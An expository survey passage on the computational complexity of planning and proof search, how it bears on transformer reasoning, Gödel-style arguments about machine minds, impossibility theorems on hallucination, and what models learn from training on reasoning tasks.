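In *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, Bylander (1994) proved that deciding whether a task of this kind has any plan is PSPACE-complete, meaning that the problem is in PSPACE and that a program can efficiently translate every other problem in PSPACE into it. In these tasks, a state is a list of conditions, each true or false, and an action's requirements and effects are called its preconditions and postconditions.

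A task with n conditions has at most 2ⁿ states. A plan never has to visit the same state twice, so if any plan exists, one exists with fewer than 2ⁿ actions. A program may not have enough memory to store that plan, but it can still find out whether there is one:

1. To decide whether a plan of at most N actions leads from state S to state G, the program picks a possible middle state M.
2. It asks whether a plan of about N/2 actions leads from S to M, and whether another leads from M to G. It answers each question in the same way, by halving again.
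3. If either answer is no, it erases its work and tries the next M.

After about n halvings, the program only has to check whether a single action leads from one state to another. It has to remember only about n unfinished questions at a time, each involving three states of n bits, which comes to about 11,000 bits for the 60 switches. The program would take far too long to be practical, but PSPACE limits only memory.

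The other half of the proof turns a computer into a planning task. In the version taught in *Planning and Optimization* (Helmert and Röger, 2025), the conditions record a Turing machine's internal state, the position of its head and the symbol in each cell of its tape. Each rule of the machine becomes one action per cell, so a machine with 30 rules and 1,000 cells becomes a task with 30,000 actions. The goal is for the machine to reach its "yes" state, so a plan is a complete record of a run that ends in "yes". Only one action is possible at each point, so the planner has no choices to make, and the difficulty is in finding out how a very long computation ends.

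Restricting planning to simple actions does not make it much easier. Bylander showed that planning remains PSPACE-complete when every action has at most two preconditions and two postconditions. The case of one precondition and one postcondition is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in NP, and Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues were still studying it in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁* (2026).

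Planning is easier if actions can make conditions true but never false. A plan then needs at most one action per condition, so a program can check it quickly and the problem is in NP. The problem is still NP-complete, because making one condition true can block an action that requires it to be false. In the switch puzzle, by contrast, actions can be undone, and more than half of all the flips turn switch 1 on or off.

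### Blocksworld, easy and hard

Planning in general is PSPACE-complete, but particular families of tasks can be far easier. The standard example is Blocksworld, where blocks stand in stacks on a table. Each move transfers a block with nothing on top of it to the table or onto another such block.

*Complexity Results for Blocks-World Planning* (Gupta and Nau, 1991) gives a method that solves any blocks-world problem. The method moves every block that is not yet in its final position to the table, then builds the goal stacks from the bottom up. No block moves more than twice, so n blocks need at most 2n moves. The plan is at most twice as long as the shortest one, because every misplaced block has to move at least once.

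Corrêa and colleagues gave language models Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks, so the recipe needs at most 954 moves. The usual PDDL version counts picking up a block and putting it down as separate actions, which raises the limit to 1,908 actions. The longest Blocksworld plan that LAMA, a conventional planner, found in those tests had 1,194 actions. Corrêa and colleagues also read the reasoning of Gemini models and found that the models often used the same recipe.

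Finding a shortest plan is harder. Suppose block a stands on b, which stands on c, while d stands on e. The goal is a stack with a on e on b, and another with d on c. Block a belongs on e, which is under d, and d belongs on c, which is under a. One of them has to go to the table first:

- If a goes first, b can move to the table, d onto c, e onto b and a onto e. That makes five moves.
- If d goes first, a still has to go to the table to free b, and the plan takes six moves.

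Gupta and Nau call such a standoff a deadlock. Moving one block to the table can break several deadlocks at once, and a shortest plan breaks all of them with as few extra moves as possible. Gupta and Nau proved that finding a shortest plan is NP-hard by translating into Blocksworld the problem of removing as few arrows as possible from a network so that no loops remain. Each loop becomes a deadlock. Choosing the move that breaks the most deadlocks at each step does not always give a shortest plan.

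A planner avoids most of this difficulty if its plans only need to be close to the shortest. The programs in Slaney and Thiebaux's *Linear time near-optimal planning in the blocks world* handled 10,000 blocks in a second, and their plans averaged well below twice the minimum length. A small change to the rules can make the domain much harder. Gupta and Nau (1992) point out in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning* that if the table has limited space and the blocks differ in size, even the shortest plan can be exponentially long. In the Tower of Hanoi, a similar puzzle, n disks have only three pegs to stand on, no disk may rest on a smaller one, and moving the whole tower takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

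These differences matter when interpreting test scores. In *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 3 Flash and two other models for Blocksworld plans, and none solved more than 20% of tasks with 30 blocks. They explain that a model that plans directly must search a space that grows exponentially with the number of objects. Thirty blocks have about 2 × 10³⁵ possible arrangements, but any valid plan counted as a success, and the recipe produces one of at most 60 moves without search. So the size of the space cannot by itself explain the failures. Mistakes in tracking the blocks are a likelier cause.

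### Searching for a proof

A program can find a proof of any provable statement in first-order logic, the logic of "for all" and "there exists" in which mathematicians can state nearly all their theorems. It generates every string of symbols in order of length and checks whether each one is a proof of the statement. If no proof exists, the program runs forever, and watching it run doesn't reveal whether it will eventually find one. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that provability in first-order logic is undecidable, meaning that no program can correctly determine, for every statement, whether it is provable.

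Some short theorems have only gigantic proofs. If a program could calculate, from the length of a theorem, a limit on the length of its shortest proof, a second program could decide whether a statement is provable by checking every string up to that limit. No program can decide provability, so the length of the shortest proof must sometimes exceed 2ⁿ, or any other computable function of the theorem's length n.

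Limiting a proof's length makes the search for it finite. In 1956 Kurt Gödel wrote to John von Neumann to ask how quickly a machine could decide whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols. If the time grew only like n or n², Gödel wrote, a machine could replace mathematicians' mental work on yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms. He thought such slow growth was entirely possible. *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs* (Buss, 2021) reproduces the letter.

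Buss (1995), in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs II*, proved that deciding whether a statement has a short proof is NP-complete, even in propositional logic, which has no "for all" or "there exists". The problem is in NP because short proofs are quick to check. Its difficulty in first-order logic can be illustrated with Fortnow's example of searching Facebook for 300 people who are all friends with each other. The statement to prove is that, given a list of all the friendships, such a group exists. If it does, a proof can name the members and cite the friendships between them; otherwise, the statement has no proof. A fast method for finding short proofs would therefore also find the group or show that there is none.

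It matters that the limit counts symbols rather than steps, because a single step can contain a formula of any length. Buss showed in 1991 that, for one standard system of first-order logic, no program can decide whether a statement has a proof of at most k steps.

Nobody has proved Gödel's hope wrong, since that would mean proving P ≠ NP. Buss proved that the time must grow at least in proportion to n, which is hardly more than the time it takes to write the proof down. In the 2021 lecture, Buss argues against Gödel's hope from the premises that mathematics is inherently difficult for people and machines, even when they work together, and that some of its hard questions amount to asking whether a proof of moderate length exists. If both are true, no practical method can answer all such questions. The first premise rests on experience, though, and experience up to 2021 may be a poor guide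 to what later machines can do.

### Proofs that have to be long

Theorists have shown that, under some restricted methods of proof, some statements have no short proof. The best-known of these methods is resolution, which many automatic solvers use. It works with clauses such as "x or y or not z", and its only rule is to conclude "A or B" from "x or A" and "not x or B". To show that a set of clauses is contradictory, a solver applies the rule until it produces an empty clause, which happens when it combines "x" with "not x".

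Resolution has no short proofs of some simple facts about counting. One such fact is that n + 1 pigeons do not fit into n holes if each hole holds only one. For 100 holes, the clauses use 10,100 variables, one for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the shortest resolution proof of this fact grows exponentially with n. Buss showed in 1987 that Hilbert-style systems, such as the one that gives the five-line proof that A implies A, can prove it in polynomial length because they can express counting.

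Haken's theorem applies directly to a language model that searches in writing. Suppose a model tries to refute the pigeon clauses by cases. It puts pigeon 1 in hole 1, follows the consequences until it reaches a contradiction, then backs up and tries hole 2. A complete record of this search translates into a resolution proof of roughly the same length, so the chain of thought must be exponentially long, however well the model has learned to choose the next case. A model can avoid the search by counting, since it needs only one sentence to observe that there are 101 pigeons and 100 holes.

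Stronger systems also have theorems that require long proofs. For a standard theory of arithmetic T, consider the statement that T has no proof of a contradiction with n or fewer symbols. Buss reports a theorem of Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák that every proof of this statement within T has at least n^ε symbols, for some fixed ε > 0. The argument closely follows one of the usual proofs of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. A sharper version raises the minimum to about n/(log n)². With n = 2¹⁰⁰⁰, which takes only a few characters to write, the minimum is on the order of 10²⁹⁵ symbols. As with the pigeons, the length depends on what the prover is allowed to use. A stronger theory that can prove T consistent has a short proof of the same statement, because if T has no proof of a contradiction at all, it has none with n or fewer symbols.

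Most theorists expect that every proof system for propositional logic has a family of true formulas whose shortest proofs grow faster than any polynomial in the length of the formula. Nobody has proved this, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP.

### What follows for language models

A transformer that writes a chain of thought of polynomial length solves only problems in P. It cannot decide for every planning task whether a plan exists unless P equals PSPACE, because every problem in PSPACE can be translated into planning in polynomial time. Sampling tokens at random is unlikely to help, since most theorists believe that randomness does not let polynomial-time programs solve more problems.

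This argument applies as much to a conventional planner with a polynomial time limit as to a transformer. It also applies to people, if a computer could simulate their thinking with at most a polynomial slowdown. Bylander assumes that "no intelligent creature has the time to perform intractable computations". On this view, people plan well because the tasks they meet have structure they can exploit, or because they accept imperfect plans.

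The limit on writing plans out does not depend on any conjecture, because a chain of thought of polynomial length cannot contain a plan that needs 2ⁿ − 1 flips of a switch. A model could still write a short program that prints the plan, which is just as useful for many purposes.

Passing the search to a conventional planner does not remove the difficulty either. Jiang and colleagues also had models translate Blocksworld tasks into PDDL for a planner to solve. Gemini 3 Flash translated every task correctly, up to 100 blocks. But the planner ran out of time as the tasks grew, so the researchers graded the translations by comparing them with correct PDDL files. Gupta and Nau's recipe would have solved every one of those tasks almost instantly, but a general-purpose planner has to find such shortcuts itself.

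### Keeping the context short

Even when an easy procedure exists, a model has to carry it out without mistakes. In *Planning with Transformers*, Futuhi and Sturtevant (2026) study errors caused by text that the model no longer needs but that builds up in its context during a long plan. Their design, called Chain of Computation, puts a small transformer in a loop with an external memory, the "structured context window". This memory is divided into numbered blocks, each holding one instruction and the information needed to carry it out. In each round, the software shows the model one block. The model writes new instructions for later blocks, any actions to add to the plan, and the number of the block to read next. For the Tower of Hanoi, "move 5 disks from peg A to peg C" becomes three instructions: move 4 disks from A to B, move disk 5 from A to C, and move 4 disks from B to C.

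Futuhi and Sturtevant support the design with a theorem. Let ε be the probability of an error in one step when the model sees only relevant text, and let c be the highest probability that a later step repairs an error. In the long run, the result is wrong with probability at least ε/(ε + c). With ε = 0.001 and c = 0.009, that is 10%. If irrelevant text accumulates, the theorem assumes that the probability of an error per step rises toward 1 − 1/V, the error rate of guessing at random among the V tokens in the vocabulary. It also assumes that the probabilities of error and repair always add up to less than 1, so the chance of repair shrinks to at most 1/V and failure becomes almost certain.

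Both results are minimum failure rates, so the loop's lower minimum does not prove that it fails less often. If errors are never repaired, both minimums are 100%. The decline toward blind guessing also depends on attention spreading over the useless text. The transformer that Merrill and Sabharwal constructed to simulate a Turing machine avoids this because its attention selects exactly the tokens it needs.

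The experiments are stronger evidence. Futuhi and Sturtevant trained small transformers from scratch on 500 random tasks for each size from 5 to 40. The models solved all 50 new tasks at every size, in Blocksworld with a single starting stack and in a puzzle about sorting a pile of pancakes by flipping the top of the pile. With only five training tasks per size, they solved none with 40 blocks. In the Tower of Hanoi, most failures came from arithmetic on block numbers. A version that always reads the top instruction of a stack needs no such arithmetic, and it solved every tower from 1 to 20 disks, the tallest of which takes 1,048,575 moves.

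A small transformer can thus carry out a procedure for a million moves if each step needs only a little text. But the researchers supplied the procedures and trained the models on the same range of task sizes that they tested, so the experiments do not show that a model would discover a procedure or extend it to larger tasks.

### The Deterministic Horizon

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, argues for a much lower limit. It claims that a transformer's accuracy collapses beyond a certain depth of reasoning, and that no amount of training can move that point. Guo tested 12 models on addition, checking proofs and navigating grids, and found collapse points between 19 and 30 steps. The formula 2.74 × ln L × √(ln d) fits them well, where L is the number of layers and d is the width (the length of the list of numbers for each token). The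 models ranged from GPT-2 Small to Llama-2 13B and included no reasoning models.

The thesis also states that the longest plan a transformer with L layers and width d can produce with a success rate of at least two thirds is at most proportional to L² log d/(log s + log a), where s is the number of states and a the number of actions. Guo gives the example of a model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096 working on Blocksworld with four blocks, which has 73 states and 12 actions. The stated limit is 89 steps, but the longest plans observed averaged between 1.4 and 1.8 steps. Guo acknowledges this fiftyfold gap and uses the bound as a guide to how planning ability scales, but does not rely on the exact number.

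Plans by newer models also cast doubt on the scaling. In Corrêa and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 produced a valid 1,729-step plan for an elevator task. A simple plan for such a task uses at most four actions per passenger: go to the passenger's floor, let them in, go to their destination and let them out. Unless the plan wasted steps, the task had more than 430 passengers. Each passenger can be waiting, aboard or delivered, which gives at least 3⁴³⁰ states. Scaling up the bound from Guo's example implies that a transformer four times as wide would need about 1,100 layers to produce this plan. OpenAI has not published GPT-5's design, but large models with public designs have around a hundred layers. One success does not establish a success rate of two thirds, but it is hard to reconcile with a limit this low.

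Two steps in the derivation help explain the mismatch. Guo assumes that a small numerical error in one reasoning step carries over to the next and grows. But a chain of thought passes through written tokens, so if the error is too small to change which token the model writes, the written token contains no trace of it. Guo also requires the information for all the steps to fit into the numbers the network holds at one position, but attention can fetch earlier results from the text.

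The thesis also uses two different units. It defines depth as the number of written tokens multiplied by the number of layers, but the experiments count steps of the task, such as digits or moves. Llama-2 7B has 32 layers and a measured horizon of about 27, so under the definition it would pass that horizon with the first token it wrote.

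## Arguments from Gödel and Turing

Searching for plans and proofs is hard for every program, and probably for people too. But some philosophers have argued from the theorems of Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing that people can do something no machine can. Computer scientists have since used the same methods to argue that no AI system can be both fully reliable and as capable as a person, and that language models will always make things up.

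### The two theorems

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference that a machine could apply. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, shows that every consistent formal system with a modest amount of arithmetic leaves some statements neither provable nor disprovable. For any such system F, Gödel showed how to write a statement about numbers that amounts to "F has no proof of this statement". If F proved it, F could also prove that this proof exists, and so would prove the statement's negation too. Since F is consistent, it has no proof of the statement, so the statement is true. The second incompleteness theorem shows that F cannot prove its own consistency.

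Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program eventually halts. If such a program existed, someone could write a second program that runs the first on the second program's own text and then does the opposite of what the first predicts.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* explains that Gödel's theorem concerns what a particular system can prove, and that a stronger system may prove a statement the first cannot. People often mistakenly take the theorem to mean that some truths have no proof at all. For example, the standard axioms for whole numbers cannot prove Goodstein's theorem, which states that certain sequences of numbers always end at 0, but Reuben Goodstein proved it in 1944 using stronger methods. A language model can also use stronger methods, since the text it writes is not restricted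 to one set of axioms.

### The Lucas-Penrose argument

The philosopher John Lucas argued in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961) that Gödel's theorem proves that minds are not machines. A machine follows definite rules from definite starting assumptions, so whatever it can establish about arithmetic is a theorem of some formal system. The machine cannot prove that system's Gödel statement, but a person can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that the statement is true. Lucas concluded that no machine can do everything a mind can do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* points out that, if Lucas is right, nobody can build a machine with the same cognitive abilities as a human being, even in principle.

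Turing had already called this sort of victory a "petty triumph" over one machine, since another machine could prove the statement. Lucas answered that the dispute is about whether any single machine could match a mind. Adding that statement as an axiom produces a new machine with its own Gödel statement, and so does adding an infinite series of such axioms by a rule.

The main objection is that Gödel's reasoning establishes only a conditional statement, that if F is consistent, its Gödel statement is true. A machine can prove that conditional too. To conclude that the Gödel statement is true, a person has to know that F is consistent, and Lucas concedes that "there is no absolute proof of this". People may have good grounds for confidence in the consistency of a small, familiar system. But Lucas's argument requires them to recognize the consistency of whatever system might match their own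 minds, including all its mistakes and odd beliefs. Even experts can be wrong about much simpler systems. In 1932, the logician Alonzo Church suggested to Gödel that the incompleteness results would not apply to a system Church had designed, which later turned out to be inconsistent.

The physicist Roger Penrose based his version of the argument on self-knowledge. Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* quotes a summary in which a person supposes that some system F captures their reasoning. They know that they are sound, meaning that they prove only truths, so F is sound, and so is F with the added assumption that F captures their reasoning. They therefore know that the Gödel statement of this enlarged system is true, although the system cannot prove it. This contradicts the supposition, so F does not capture their reasoning. The argument is weak because nobody can be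 certain that they are sound. A recent restatement in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) relies on people's ability to intuit the consistency of "many" formal systems, but a system that models the person's own mind may not be among them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a wide consensus that arguments of this kind fail. Gödel concluded more cautiously in 1951 that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or some problems about equations in whole numbers are absolutely unsolvable. He was inclined to reject the second possibility but did not claim to have proved the first.

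*Provability of Consistency* (2026) disputes the argument's claim about machines. It holds that the sentence Gödel used to express consistency is stronger than consistency requires, and that ordinary arithmetic can verify its own consistency in the sense David Hilbert had in mind. If that is right, machines don't have the limitation Lucas attributed to them. The objection about people's knowledge of their own soundness applies whether or not the paper is right.

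### Accurate, trusted and human-level

Turing took fallibility to be part of the answer. In a 1947 lecture, which Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing Quotes* cites, he said that a machine expected to be infallible "cannot also be intelligent". Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove a theorem in this spirit. They do not claim that people surpass every machine. Their theorem concerns AI systems that may decline to answer, and it uses three definitions:

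- A system is **accurate** if it never makes a false claim. On every input, it either answers correctly or abstains, for example by outputting "don't know".
- A group of people **trusts** a system if they assume that it is accurate. The assumption may rest on a proof, on testing or on both, and it may be mistaken.
- A system is **human-level** if it has some chance of solving every instance of a task for which a person has a provably correct solution.

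They prove that no system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at once. The simplest case concerns checking whether programs are "well-behaved", meaning that they halt on every input. Let A be any AI system that does this job, and suppose for now that A always finishes and always gives the same output for the same program. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program that runs A on the program's own text. If A outputs "well-behaved", the program loops forever. Otherwise it halts. There are three possibilities:

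| A's output | What the program does | Result for A |
|---|---|---|
| "Well-behaved" | Loops forever | False claim |
| "Not well-behaved" | Halts | False claim |
| "Don't know" | Halts | No claim |

An accurate A must therefore abstain. Someone who trusts that A is accurate can reason that it does not output "well-behaved", because that would be false, so the program takes its other branch and halts. This is a short proof of the correct answer, but A cannot give that answer.

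The full proof also covers systems that use randomness or sometimes fail to halt. Instead of running A, the program receives a program P and a written record of a possible run of A on P. If the record is invalid or does not end in "well-behaved", the program returns 0. Otherwise, it runs P on the same pair of inputs and puts "Not" in front of the result. If A is accurate, this always halts, because A certifies only programs that halt. But if A could certify this program, someone could give the program its own text and the record of that certification. Its output would then have to equal itself with "Not" in front, which is impossible, so the program would never halt and A's certificate would be false. An accurate A therefore has no chance of certifying the program, even if A makes random choices.

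A similar construction works for other facts about what programs do. For instance, one can write a program that enters a harmful state if and only if A certifies that program as harmless. If A is accurate and running A causes no harm, the program is harmless but A can never certify it.

### Plans, graphs and probabilities

For planning, Panigrahy and Sharan reverse the construction. Their program halts if A outputs "does not halt" and loops forever otherwise. An accurate A has to abstain again, and someone who trusts A can prove that the program never halts. Panigrahy and Sharan then encode the program's run as a planning task, much as Bylander did with Turing machines, and make halting the goal. A short proof shows that no plan exists, but A must output "don't know".

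Bylander's planning tasks have finitely many states, so a search eventually ends. Panigrahy and Sharan allow infinitely many states, in which case no program can solve every planning task.

They also prove a version in which a plan does exist, provided that A always finishes. The program now loops forever if A outputs "always halts" and halts otherwise. An accurate A never gives that output, so the program halts, and the plan consists of the steps of its run. Running the program is enough to find the plan, and this takes only slightly longer than running A, since the program runs A to the end and then does a little more.

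Their result on graph reachability uses only finite networks whose links are generated by a short program. For any size T, they construct a network on which A must abstain if it runs for fewer than about T steps, although a proof of fixed length shows that the target is unreachable. The network represents a program that halts if A outputs "does not halt within T steps" and otherwise loops. If A gave that output early, the program would halt a few steps later, still within the limit, and A would be wrong. With T equal to a trillion, A needs about a trillion steps to settle the question, but someone who trusts A can prove the answer in a paragraph. Given more time, a system can follow the program for T steps and report the result. The limit is therefore on speed and does not depend on undecidability.

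A system might seem able to escape by giving probabilities in place of firm answers. Panigrahy and Sharan call a system calibrated if, whenever it outputs "halts" with some probability p above zero, the program's actual chance of halting is within 0.25 of p. The same must hold for "does not halt". Their program runs A on its own text again and again to estimate p, then loops if p seems to be above one half and halts if p seems to be below:

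- If p is above 0.5, the program halts at most 1% of the time.
- If p is between 0 and 0.5, it halts at least 99% of the time.
- If p is exactly 0.5, the estimate rarely settles, and the program halts at most 10% of the time.

None of these is close enough to p, so a calibrated A can never output "halts". The program then halts at least 99% of the time. Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that A always abstains, but their proof rules out only "halts". Under their definition, A could still output "does not halt" up to about a quarter of the time, which is no better than abstaining.

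Panigrahy and Sharan also define calibration more strictly than usual. A weather forecaster is usually considered calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast, even if the forecasts for some days are bad. Panigrahy and Sharan require a match for every program, including one designed to prevent it.

### Where the person's advantage comes from

Without trusting A, the person can prove only that the program halts *if* A is accurate. A language model could write out the same proof, but it cannot correctly drop the "if" and output "well-behaved", because that output would make the program loop. The person can safely conclude that the program halts only if A is accurate. If A is inaccurate, it may output "well-behaved", and the program will then loop forever despite the person's proof that it halts. In the simplest version, the person can also get the answer without trusting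 A by running the program and waiting for it to halt.

The same construction applies to people. Suppose a program asks a careful mathematician whether it will halt, loops if she answers yes, and halts if she gives any other answer. She cannot correctly answer yes, but a colleague who knows how careful she is can predict that the program will halt. A second AI system could make the same kind of prediction about A and solve the instance that A cannot. The limit applies to any solver, human or machine, whose own answer controls the program.

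Every hard instance in the theorem contains A itself or a description of how A runs. Delivery schedules and ordinary theorems do not have this form. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their results concern the worst case and that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting instances. They also suggest, "somewhat more speculatively", that programs which call a general-purpose AI system on themselves may not be implausible. Retraining A to handle its own instance produces a new system with a new hard instance, as in Lucas's exchange with Turing, but the new instance is just as artificial.

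The result also depends heavily on the definition of "human-level". Under it, a system that could prove every theorem ever published but had to abstain on this one program would fall below human level. Panigrahy and Sharan defend the definition by comparison with chess, arguing that if a system struggled with positions that most players can solve, people would doubt that it had captured human reasoning. The comparison is inexact because the program's behavior, unlike a chess position, depends on the system's judgment of it.

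Panigrahy and Sharan add that human reasoning is also error-prone and limited by time and memory, and that they are not arguing that it is strictly superior. No current language model meets their definition of accuracy, since all of them sometimes make false claims. The theorem describes what a model would have to give up on certain inputs to be perfectly reliable, and does not explain the mistakes that models make today.

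### "Hallucination is Inevitable"

Researchers call a plausible but false output a hallucination. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) set out to prove that no amount of training can eliminate such errors. They treat a language model as a program that gives an output for every input, and represent the truth as a function that assigns one correct output to each input. Under their definition, a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it gives a wrong output for at least one input.

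Their proof uses diagonalization, a method that Georg Cantor introduced to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. List all the models of some kind, counting each stage of training as a separate model, and list all possible questions. Then choose the truth so that it contradicts model 0 on question 0, model 1 on question 1, and so on:

| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
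| Model 0 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 1 | no | **no** | yes |
| Model 2 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Chosen truth | no | yes | no |

Every model on the list is wrong at least once. With more than two possible answers, the correct answer to each question can differ from the answers given by the model with the same number and all earlier models. Model 5, for example, is then wrong on question 5 and every later question. So each model makes infinitely many errors, whatever its architecture, training data or prompt.

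The proof starts from a list of models rather than from facts that people care about. It constructs a function that contradicts every model on the list and treats that function as the truth. This establishes that no training procedure can learn every computable function. If the list contains every model that runs in polynomial time, for example, the constructed function takes longer than polynomial time to compute. Xu and colleagues apply the conclusion to real models because they consider their formal world part of the real one. But the theorem gives no reason to think that people's actual questions involve such constructed functions.

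Xu and colleagues also describe ways around their theorem. A model that always responds "I don't know" never hallucinates, though their formal definition would count that response as an error wherever the truth is something else. The theorem does not apply to a model that draws on databases or other tools, because it gets information about the truth from outside its training examples. They also note that their work does not account for errors on problems well within a model's abilities and offers little insight into probabilities.

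The result in *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (2024) also depends on whether an AI may abstain. Consistent reasoning here means handling equivalent requests, such as "Tell me the time!" and "What is the time?", equally well. The paper proves that for some problems, including some in basic arithmetic, an AI that always answers and reasons consistently must give wrong answers infinitely often. Another AI that does not reason consistently gets the same set of problems right. As in Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem, the impossibility comes from combining requirements that a system might meet separately.

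### Infinitely many errors with a tiny probability

Some writers treat the diagonal argument as a practical limit. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, conclude that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional" because models make infinitely many errors. Their proof of infinitely many errors contains a slip. On question k, it contradicts the model whose index is the remainder when k is divided by k + 1. That remainder is always k, so the proof contradicts each model only once. Xu and colleagues' proof does not have this problem, but a model can make infinitely many errors and still make them rarely.

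Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the diagonal theorem and prove a second one about probability. If questions come at random from a fixed distribution, and the training data are questions from that distribution with correct answers, then some training method makes the probability of a wrong answer arbitrarily small, given enough data. This holds whatever the correct answers are, even if no program can compute them.

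Both theorems can be true because an infinite set of questions can have a very small total probability. Suppose that question 0 comes up with probability 1/2, question 1 with probability 1/4, question 2 with probability 1/8, and so on. A model that is wrong on question 20 and every later question makes infinitely many errors, but the total probability of those questions is only about one in a million (2⁻²⁰).

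Suzuki and colleagues' proof uses rote memorization. The program stores the answer to every training question up to a certain length and returns a blank for anything else. Very long questions are rare, and there are only finitely many shorter ones, so with enough data the program will have seen nearly all the questions likely to come up. The data required can be enormous, since 26 letters and a space form about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of 20 characters. Suzuki and colleagues show that, without further assumptions about language or truth, no method can do much better in the worst case. They do not propose memorization as a practical method, and they expect realistic assumptions to reduce the data required.

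Their theorem therefore implies little about whether a model can prove something new. A memorizer returns a blank for any theorem missing from its data. A small average error also doesn't protect against someone who chooses questions deliberately. Panigrahy and Sharan's program would almost never come up by chance, but anyone with access to A could write it. The reply does refute the inference from diagonalization to everyday unreliability. Suzuki and colleagues argue that if a model often gives wrong answers to ordinary questions, the cause lies in its data or its algorithms, including how much computation the algorithms need.

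## What models learn when trained on reasoning tasks

Training changes a transformer's weights in small steps, each of which makes correct output on some examples slightly more likely. The theorems on expressive power show that good weights exist for many tasks, but training can fail to find them because other weights may fit the same examples and be easier to reach. For instance, the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two factors, so a model can get that digit right without learning to multiply. In other cases, the examples don't show which small change would help, just as a combination lock doesn't show when three of its four digits are right.

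### Multiplication by matching pieces

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, looked for shortcuts in how language models handle three tasks: multiplying whole numbers, solving logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and picking numbers from a list to get the largest sum without picking two that are next to each other. With no extra training, ChatGPT got 55% of three-digit by three-digit products right, and GPT-4 got 59%. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-3 for each task, using about 1.8 million multiplication questions, 142,000 list problems and 41,000 logic puzzles.

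GPT-3 became almost perfect on new questions of the sizes it had trained on, but failed on larger ones. Worked solutions that spelled out every intermediate step did not change this. A much longer training run on multiplication, which made 60 passes through the data and cost $50,000, did not change it either.

To find out what GPT-3 had learned, Dziri and colleagues broke each calculation into a graph of small steps and searched the training data for parts of that graph. These parts appeared much more often there when GPT-3 had answered correctly than when it had not. The researchers concluded that GPT-3 was matching fragments of calculations it had seen rather than applying general rules. When GPT-3 multiplied four-digit by two-digit numbers, a size missing from the training data, 82.3% of its correct answers came with at least one error in the written working.

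*Faith and Fate* also argues that transformers may be inherently limited on such tasks because errors build up, and it derives the same minimum failure rate as Futuhi and Sturtevant's theorem. But this minimum applies to any system that makes occasional mistakes when calculating, and better training can make errors rarer or repairs more likely. Dziri and colleagues note that all three tasks are within transformers' expressive power, and that they could not afford to test larger models or more data. Their experiments show what GPT-3 learned from these examples but do not establish a limit on transformers.

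### The first step of a path

Developers usually train a model to predict each token from the correct text before it, a method called teacher forcing. When the model later generates text, it builds on its own output, including any mistakes. Critics often point out that even rare errors add up over a long answer. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, respond that a checker could catch these errors if the model had learned to predict well. They then describe a task on which teacher forcing prevents the model from learning to predict well.

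In this task, several paths lead out from a central node. The model receives the links in random order, along with the central node and a goal at the end of one path, and has to write the route. If the paths are 7→3→9 and 7→4→2 and the goal is 2, the correct answer is 7, 4, 2. During training, the model receives "7, 4" before predicting 2, so it only needs to look up the link that leaves 4. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's cues.

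The lookup doesn't work for the choice between 3 and 4. To predict that token, the model has to trace the path back from the goal, and on a longer path every step of the trace must be correct before the prediction improves. With ten candidate operations for each of five steps, only one of 100,000 combinations might work. The model could have learned to trace paths from the other tokens, but once it can predict them by lookup, it learns nothing more from them.

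Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer, the pretrained GPT-2 Large and a Mamba model on 200,000 examples. All three learned to reproduce the training answers, but on new graphs of the same shape they did no better than picking a path at random. With five paths, that means 20% accuracy. Three further experiments support the explanation:

- When the researchers supplied a randomly chosen first node, the models nearly always followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.
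- When the models had to write the route backward from the goal, even those trained from scratch learned the task, since every step was now a lookup.
- When the researchers hid the correct answer's earlier tokens during training, some models learned the easier graphs, but most could not fit even the training data.

*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) also calls the results of hiding tokens inconsistent, but treats them as further evidence against teacher forcing.

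The reversed version shows that the architecture was not the obstacle. A model could also write the path backward as a chain of thought, then rewrite it in forward order. Bachmann and Nagarajan's training text contained no such intermediate step, so their result concerns training on answers alone.

### Training that provably finds the steps

Theorists have since proved that training can find good weights when the text does include the steps. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, analyze a one-layer transformer that learns to write down the state of a small system after each action. They prove that gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights, finds a correct procedure even for problems as hard as the five-cup puzzle, which a transformer probably cannot solve in a single pass.

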